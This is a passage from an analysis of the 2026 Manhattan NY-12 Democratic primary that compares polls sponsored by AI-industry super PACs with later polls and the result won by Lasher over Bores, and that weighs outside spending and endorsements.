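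It would also have had to begin before 10 December, when Think Big paid for its first ad. Think Big does not seem to have paid for a baseline. The FEC lists its total spending for 2025 as $118,353, only $3 more than that ad cost, with no debts at the end of the year. Leading the Future or one of its donors could have paid for an earlier poll, but none is public.

Campaign Legal Center lists four Think Big payments for polling between 29 January and 3 March, totaling $520,050. The list does not name the pollsters or the districts, and some of the money was probably for Illinois, where the group was supporting two other House candidates. But the total is far more than two polls of 300 people would normally cost, so Leading the Future may well have had better evidence about its ads than the figures it gave to Transformer.

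## Later polls, final spending and the vote

Pollsters published seven more surveys of the primary between mid-March and early June. Schlossberg, who was first in three of the four earlier polls, lost ground. By May the contest was mainly between Bores and Lasher, the two candidates on whom the February polls had disagreed most. Lasher beat Bores by four points on 23 June.

### Vote choice from March to June

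| Pollster | Sponsor | Dates in 2026 | Likely voters | Bores | Lasher | Schlossberg | Conway | Other | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hart | Bores's campaign | 9 to 13 March | 404 | 19% | 14% | 22% | 10% | 6% | 28% |
| Honan | Grand Penn Community Alliance | 16 to 22 April | 300 | 19% | 28% | 20% | 9% | none reported | 23% |
| Hart | probably Bores's campaign | 6 to 9 May | 400 | 21% | 20% | 17% | 10% | 4% | 28% |
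| Tavern | unconfirmed | 11 to 15 May | 910 | 20% | 16% | 17% | 9% | 10% | 28% |
| GQR | probably Conway's campaign | 12 to 14 May | 500 | 26% | 23% | 14% | 17% | 20%, with undecided | 20%, with other |
| Emerson | PIX11, a television station | 16 to 17 May | 425 | 20% | 22% | 11% | 10% | 5% | 32% |
| Siena, voters aged 50 and over only | AARP | 27 May to 1 June | 416 | 21% | 32% | 9% | 13% | 2% | 21% |

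The sponsors marked "probably" are a guess from each firm's earlier work in the race.

Differences between the figures in a column reflect both changes in opinion and differences between firms, so the safest comparisons are between two polls by the same firm. Only the Hart and GQR polls allow such a comparison here.

Between Hart Research Associates' two polls, Bores rose from 19% to 21%, well within the 5.5-point margin of error for that change. Lasher rose from 14% to 20%, just beyond his 5.2-point margin. Schlossberg's fall from 22% to 17% could be chance. The polls therefore suggest that Lasher was catching up during the spring while Bores's support stayed about the same. If Bores's campaign paid for both polls, the finding is a little more believable, because it was unfavorable to him.

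GQR found much larger changes. Between its poll of late February and early March and its May poll, Bores rose from 11% to 26%, Lasher rose from 11% to 23%, and Schlossberg fell from 25% to 14%. But the two polls seem to have treated undecided voters differently. In the first, 33% were undecided and 3% chose another candidate. In May the two groups together made up only 20%, when Hart, Tavern and Emerson were each finding around 30% undecided. GQR may have pressed people harder for an answer in May, or told them something about the candidates first.

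Among people who chose one of the four main candidates, Bores rose from about 17% to 33%, Lasher rose from 17% to 29%, and Schlossberg fell from 40% to 18%. The change in undecided voters can't explain all of that. Among all respondents, Bores and Lasher together gained 27 points, while the other and undecided group shrank by only 16. Even if that entire 16 points had gone to Bores and Lasher, they would still have needed another 11, which is how much Schlossberg lost.

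The two firms' results are hard to reconcile. If both were right, Bores jumped from 11% to 19% in about ten days in early March, hardly moved for two months according to Hart, and then reached 26% in GQR's poll a few days later. More likely, the firms reached somewhat different people or asked their questions differently, as the two AI groups' pollsters probably did in February.

Bores led three of the four May polls by one to three points, and Lasher led the fourth, by Emerson College Polling, by two. None of these leads was larger than its poll's margin of error. Together the polls show a close race with many undecided voters, and the order in which they appeared is not good evidence of a late switch from Bores to Lasher.

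Lasher had a clear lead in only two polls, and both call for some caution. *Polling Results* (Honan, 2026) reported that he was eight points ahead in April, only slightly more than the margin of error for that lead. The poll's client wanted a new Penn Station and had no obvious reason to prefer any of the candidates. But 38% of respondents viewed Lasher unfavorably, compared with 6% in Hart's survey five weeks earlier. All four candidates had unfavorable ratings of about 40%, which is strange for the two state legislators among them, whom many voters did not know. Perhaps the question discouraged people from saying they had no opinion. Whatever the reason, the poll's respondents look unlike those in the other surveys.

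Siena's poll for AARP (2026) covered only voters aged 50 and over, reached by landline and cell phone. It found Lasher ahead by 11 points, well outside the margin of error. In Hart's March sample, 62% of likely voters were at least 50. If the share was similar in June, Bores would have needed a lead of about 18 points among younger voters to tie overall. AARP still described the race as fluid because 21% of the older voters were undecided.

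Emerson's poll also found a gap between men and women similar to the one Public Policy Polling had found in the Public First poll. Men preferred Bores to Lasher by 27% to 19%, and women preferred Lasher by 24% to 15%. The similarity suggests that the gap was real, though both firms relied heavily on text messages and could have shared a bias.

### The result and its geography

Lasher received 41,940 of the 107,890 votes, or 38.9%, and Bores received 37,637, or 34.9%. Schlossberg had 10.9%, Nina Schwalbe 7.2% and Conway 6.1%. Three minor candidates and write-ins shared the remaining 2%.

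Lasher gained 17 points and Bores 15 from Emerson's poll, which had ended a little over five weeks earlier. Their combined gain of 32 points equaled the share of voters who had been undecided. Some people must also have switched between candidates, but the totals suggest that late deciders split fairly evenly between the two leaders, slightly favoring Lasher. Schwalbe also gained support late. She had 4% in Hart's March poll and 2% among older voters in AARP's poll, and City & State's *Micah takes Manhattan* noted that her recognition grew only toward the end of the race.

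The vote only partly matched the Public First poll, in which Bores and Lasher each led the other by about 20 points on his own side of Manhattan. Lasher won the Upper West Side comfortably, consistent with the poll.

Lasher won many Upper East Side precincts that people had expected Bores to carry. The February poll had not ruled this out, since most East Siders had no opinion of Lasher then, and a campaign can win over voters who don't know a candidate much more easily than voters who dislike him.

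Bores did best in the younger parts of the district, winning Midtown, Kips Bay on the East Side and Hudson Yards on the far West Side. His support followed age as well as neighborhood, which fits the Public First poll, where he did best among the youngest respondents.

Manhattan's East Side and West Side have competed for power before, and Our Town's *Will NY-12’s Democratic Primary Be Another Battle* (2026) noted a week before the vote that the West Side had won the recent contests. In 2022, after redistricting put two sitting members of Congress in the same district, Nadler of the West Side beat Carolyn Maloney of the East Side. The candidates knew that a home base might not be enough, so Lasher opened an office across from Stuyvesant Town, on the East Side, and Bores canvassed outside an Upper West Side school.

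### How the two February polls compare with the result

About a third of respondents in each February poll were undecided. Because an election result has no undecided voters, the usual way to compare a poll with it is to divide the undecided respondents among the candidates in proportion to each candidate's support. In the Public First poll, 70% of respondents chose a candidate, so Bores's 20% becomes 20/0.70, or 29%. In the Leading the Future poll, 64% chose a candidate, including the 11% who chose minor candidates, so Bores's 11% becomes 17%.

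| | Result | Public First poll | Leading the Future poll | GQR poll, February to March |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bores | 34.9% | 29% | 17% | 17% |
| Lasher | 38.9% | 27% | 9% | 17% |
| Schlossberg | 10.9% | 26% | 36% | 38% |
| Conway | 6.1% | 19% | 20% | 24% |
| Average miss, in points | | 11 | 22 | 21 |

The Public First poll's error was about half that of the Leading the Future poll. It showed the top two finishers in the lead, but in the wrong order. The Leading the Future poll placed the eventual winner fourth and the distant third-place finisher first. Both polls greatly overstated support for Schlossberg and Conway.

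The comparison is slightly unfair to both polls, because one offered no minor candidates and the other offered several who later withdrew. Counting only votes for the four main candidates removes that problem and doesn't change the conclusion. The average miss is then 13 points for the Public First poll and 25 for the Leading the Future poll.

The result is a fair test of which poll better predicted the June vote, but a poor test of which was right in February, because both firms asked how people intended to vote at the time, almost four months before the primary. Some voters certainly changed their minds after that. If the Public First poll was exactly right, Schlossberg and Conway fell from a combined 31% to 17%, a loss of 14 points even if no undecided voters joined them. If the Leading the Future poll was exactly right, they fell from 36% to 17%, a loss of 19 points.

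Smaller shifts are generally more likely than larger ones, which slightly favors the Public First poll. But GQR's two polls show that larger shifts were possible, since Schlossberg lost 11 points in them by mid-May even as the number of undecided voters fell. Someone who trusts GQR's first poll can reasonably believe that Bores was at 11% in February and rose later.

The Public First poll's question order may also have helped it come closer to the June result. Its respondents heard the main candidates' names before choosing one, and by June, months of mail, television and debates had made those names familiar to the whole electorate.

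How close an early poll comes to the result is partly a matter of luck, and even later polls can miss widely. By the same calculation, Emerson missed by an average of about 6.5 points in mid-May. Tavern missed by about 11, as much as the Public First poll had in February, although Tavern interviewed 910 people much closer to the vote.

Prediction markets had the right winner in March, when neither AI group's poll did. Bettors were predicting who would win in June, which was not what pollsters asked, and could consider things that most voters did not yet know. Nadler had endorsed Lasher on 9 February, according to Ballotpedia's *Micah Lasher (D) defeated Alex Bores (D)* (2026), and people who follow local politics knew the West Side's record well. One correct favorite is not much evidence that markets beat polls in general, but it does show that informed people had reasons to expect a Lasher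 win.

### The final spending totals

News organizations report similar figures for the Leading the Future network's spending against Bores, but their figures for outside groups' spending to support him differ by about $6 million. NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* gives the lowest total after the vote, and *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) gives the highest.

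| | Against Bores | For Bores | Whose support it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown and colleagues, 17 June | more than $7 million | more than $10 million | groups partly funded by Anthropic |
| NOTUS, after the vote | about $8 million | about $13 million | the Public First network |
| City & State, after the vote | about $8 million | about $18 million | Anthropic-linked groups and Chris Larsen's super PAC |
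| Rogelberg, 26 June | $8 million | $19 million | "pro-safety" super PACs, including Public First's |

Most of the difference is probably money from Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire who has also invested in Anthropic. Brown and colleagues reported shortly before the vote that Larsen had pledged $3.5 million on top of what the Anthropic-funded groups were spending. City & State, using a count by Politico, included a super PAC that Larsen funded, while NOTUS's figure covers only Public First.

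Adding Larsen's pledge to NOTUS's $13 million gives $16.5 million, still $1.5 million to $2.5 million short. Larsen may have spent more than he pledged, and Dream NYC, the small super PAC that supported Bores early on, may account for some of the rest. The $13 million figure is reasonable for the Public First network alone, and $18 million to $19 million is reasonable for all spending by AI and cryptocurrency donors on Bores's behalf.

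In a statement after his defeat, Bores said that a handful of oligarchs had spent "over $10 million" to make an example of the race (quoted in Moore, 2026, *New York primary could forecast future for Democrats*). That is more than any of these counts, though close to the sum Leading the Future had threatened to spend in 2025.

The $2.55 million in Transformer's March article was less than a tenth of the final $27 million. In March the attackers had outspent Bores's supporters by more than three to one, but by the end his supporters had outspent the attackers by at least 1.6 to one, or 2.4 to one if Larsen's money is included. Voters in June had seen a very different campaign from the one the February respondents had seen, so neither Bores's defeat nor his rise from the February polls is much evidence of whether the early attacks were working.

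### Bloomberg's money and the endorsements

A super PAC funded by Michael Bloomberg spent $10 million to support Lasher, according to NOTUS. That is more than Leading the Future's network spent against Bores, and more than six times the $1.56 million Lasher's own campaign had spent by 3 June. Rogelberg correctly wrote that no AI company spent big money to elect Lasher, but Lasher won with substantial outside support.

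Bloomberg endorsed Lasher after the polls of late February, and the money that followed could have made Lasher better known on the East Side. If Bores lost ground to Lasher, the cause could have been Think Big's attacks, Bloomberg's support for Lasher, or both.

Spending alone did not determine the result. Conway's campaign had spent $5.7 million by 3 June, about as much as the Bores, Lasher and Schlossberg campaigns combined, but Conway finished fifth. Outside support for Bores was also well above Bloomberg's $10 million.

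Nadler's endorsement may have mattered more than the early polls suggested. It came on the last day of the earlier Leading the Future poll, which had Lasher at 8%. The same firm's poll about two weeks later had him at 6%. The margin of error for the change was about four points, so the polls could have missed a small gain, but there was no sudden jump. Many voters may not have heard about the endorsement until Lasher's campaign and Bloomberg's super PAC had spent months advertising for him. Nadler had represented the West Side for decades, so his endorsement also gave Lasher an appeal to voters there that AI money could not easily buy.

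Governor Kathy Hochul also endorsed Lasher, as had two former candidates for the seat, Liam Elkind and Erik Bottcher. Hochul's approval rating in the Public First poll gives some idea of how much her endorsement could help. It was 65% among all respondents and 74% among those over 65, the group in which Bores was weakest. Mayor Zohran Mamdani, whose candidates won the city's three other competitive House primaries that night, endorsed nobody in this race.

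Maloney, the state AFL-CIO, the city's teachers' union and several other large unions supported Bores. Lasher and Schlossberg both attacked him over his financial support from Anthropic and Larsen, and suggested that he would do the cryptocurrency industry's bidding in Congress. The spending in his favor could therefore have cost him some votes, and the attacks on him could have won him some. None of the later polls measured either effect.

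### How each side read the outcome

In the victory speech, Lasher told the two big AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you." Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on building data centers, according to Axios. The legislator Leading the Future had targeted lost to a candidate who supported the policy the group objected to.

Journalists disagreed about whether Bores's defeat was a win for Leading the Future. NOTUS called it one of the group's first victories in a competitive election, while Axios wrote that it was not "a simple tale of AI super PAC money yielding results". City & State listed OpenAI among the night's winners, although the money came from Leading the Future's donors, including OpenAI's president. Much of the disagreement is about what counts as success. Defeating Bores was the immediate aim of the attacks, but the district will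 probably still have a representative who favors regulating AI.

If the group mainly wanted to frighten other legislators, the evidence from that week was discouraging. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah whose AI transparency bill the White House had opposed, won a state Senate primary the same day after campaigning openly against AI super PAC money. But this was one race in a very different place, and election results don't show whether other legislators quietly decided not to introduce bills.

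Leading the Future did not publicly celebrate Bores's loss. When Axios asked about it, Josh Vlasto said only that the group would continue to support candidates who favor a national framework for AI. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI safety advocacy group Encode AI, took this restraint as a sign that Leading the Future knew it was not responsible for the loss. The group could equally have held back because the winner, Lasher, was not its ally, or because claiming credit would have helped his critics.

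NOTUS described the defeat as a disappointment for Public First. Adam Kovacevich of Chamber of Progress told Rogelberg that the network had wanted to say it had elected "a vocal AI regulation champion". Kovacevich thought it was too early to call either side's strategy a complete success or failure, and doubted that AI was a top priority for voters. Rogelberg cited a Blue Rose Research survey of more than 6,000 people in which AI ranked 29th of 39 issues, though it had risen faster than any other. The survey was national, so it does not show how much AI mattered to Manhattan Democrats after months of ads about it.

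Calvin told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future became involved, and that the backlash to its spending "elevated Bores to within a few thousand votes of a congressional seat". Calvin was right about the margin, which was 4,303 votes, but the claim about earlier polling is difficult to check. The earliest public poll, which had Bores at 9%, took place in February, two months after the attacks began, so Calvin must have been relying on private polling or a general impression of the race.

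Even if Bores did start in single digits, his rise is weak evidence of a backlash. Little-known candidates who become front-runners in a crowded primary usually rise a long way, whether or not they are attacked. Lasher, who faced no attack from either AI group like the one on Bores, rose further, from 6% in the Leading the Future poll to 38.9% of the vote, compared with 11% to 34.9% for Bores. Moore, reporting for NPR, thought it was unclear whether the AI industry's attention had helped or hurt Bores's chances of winning.
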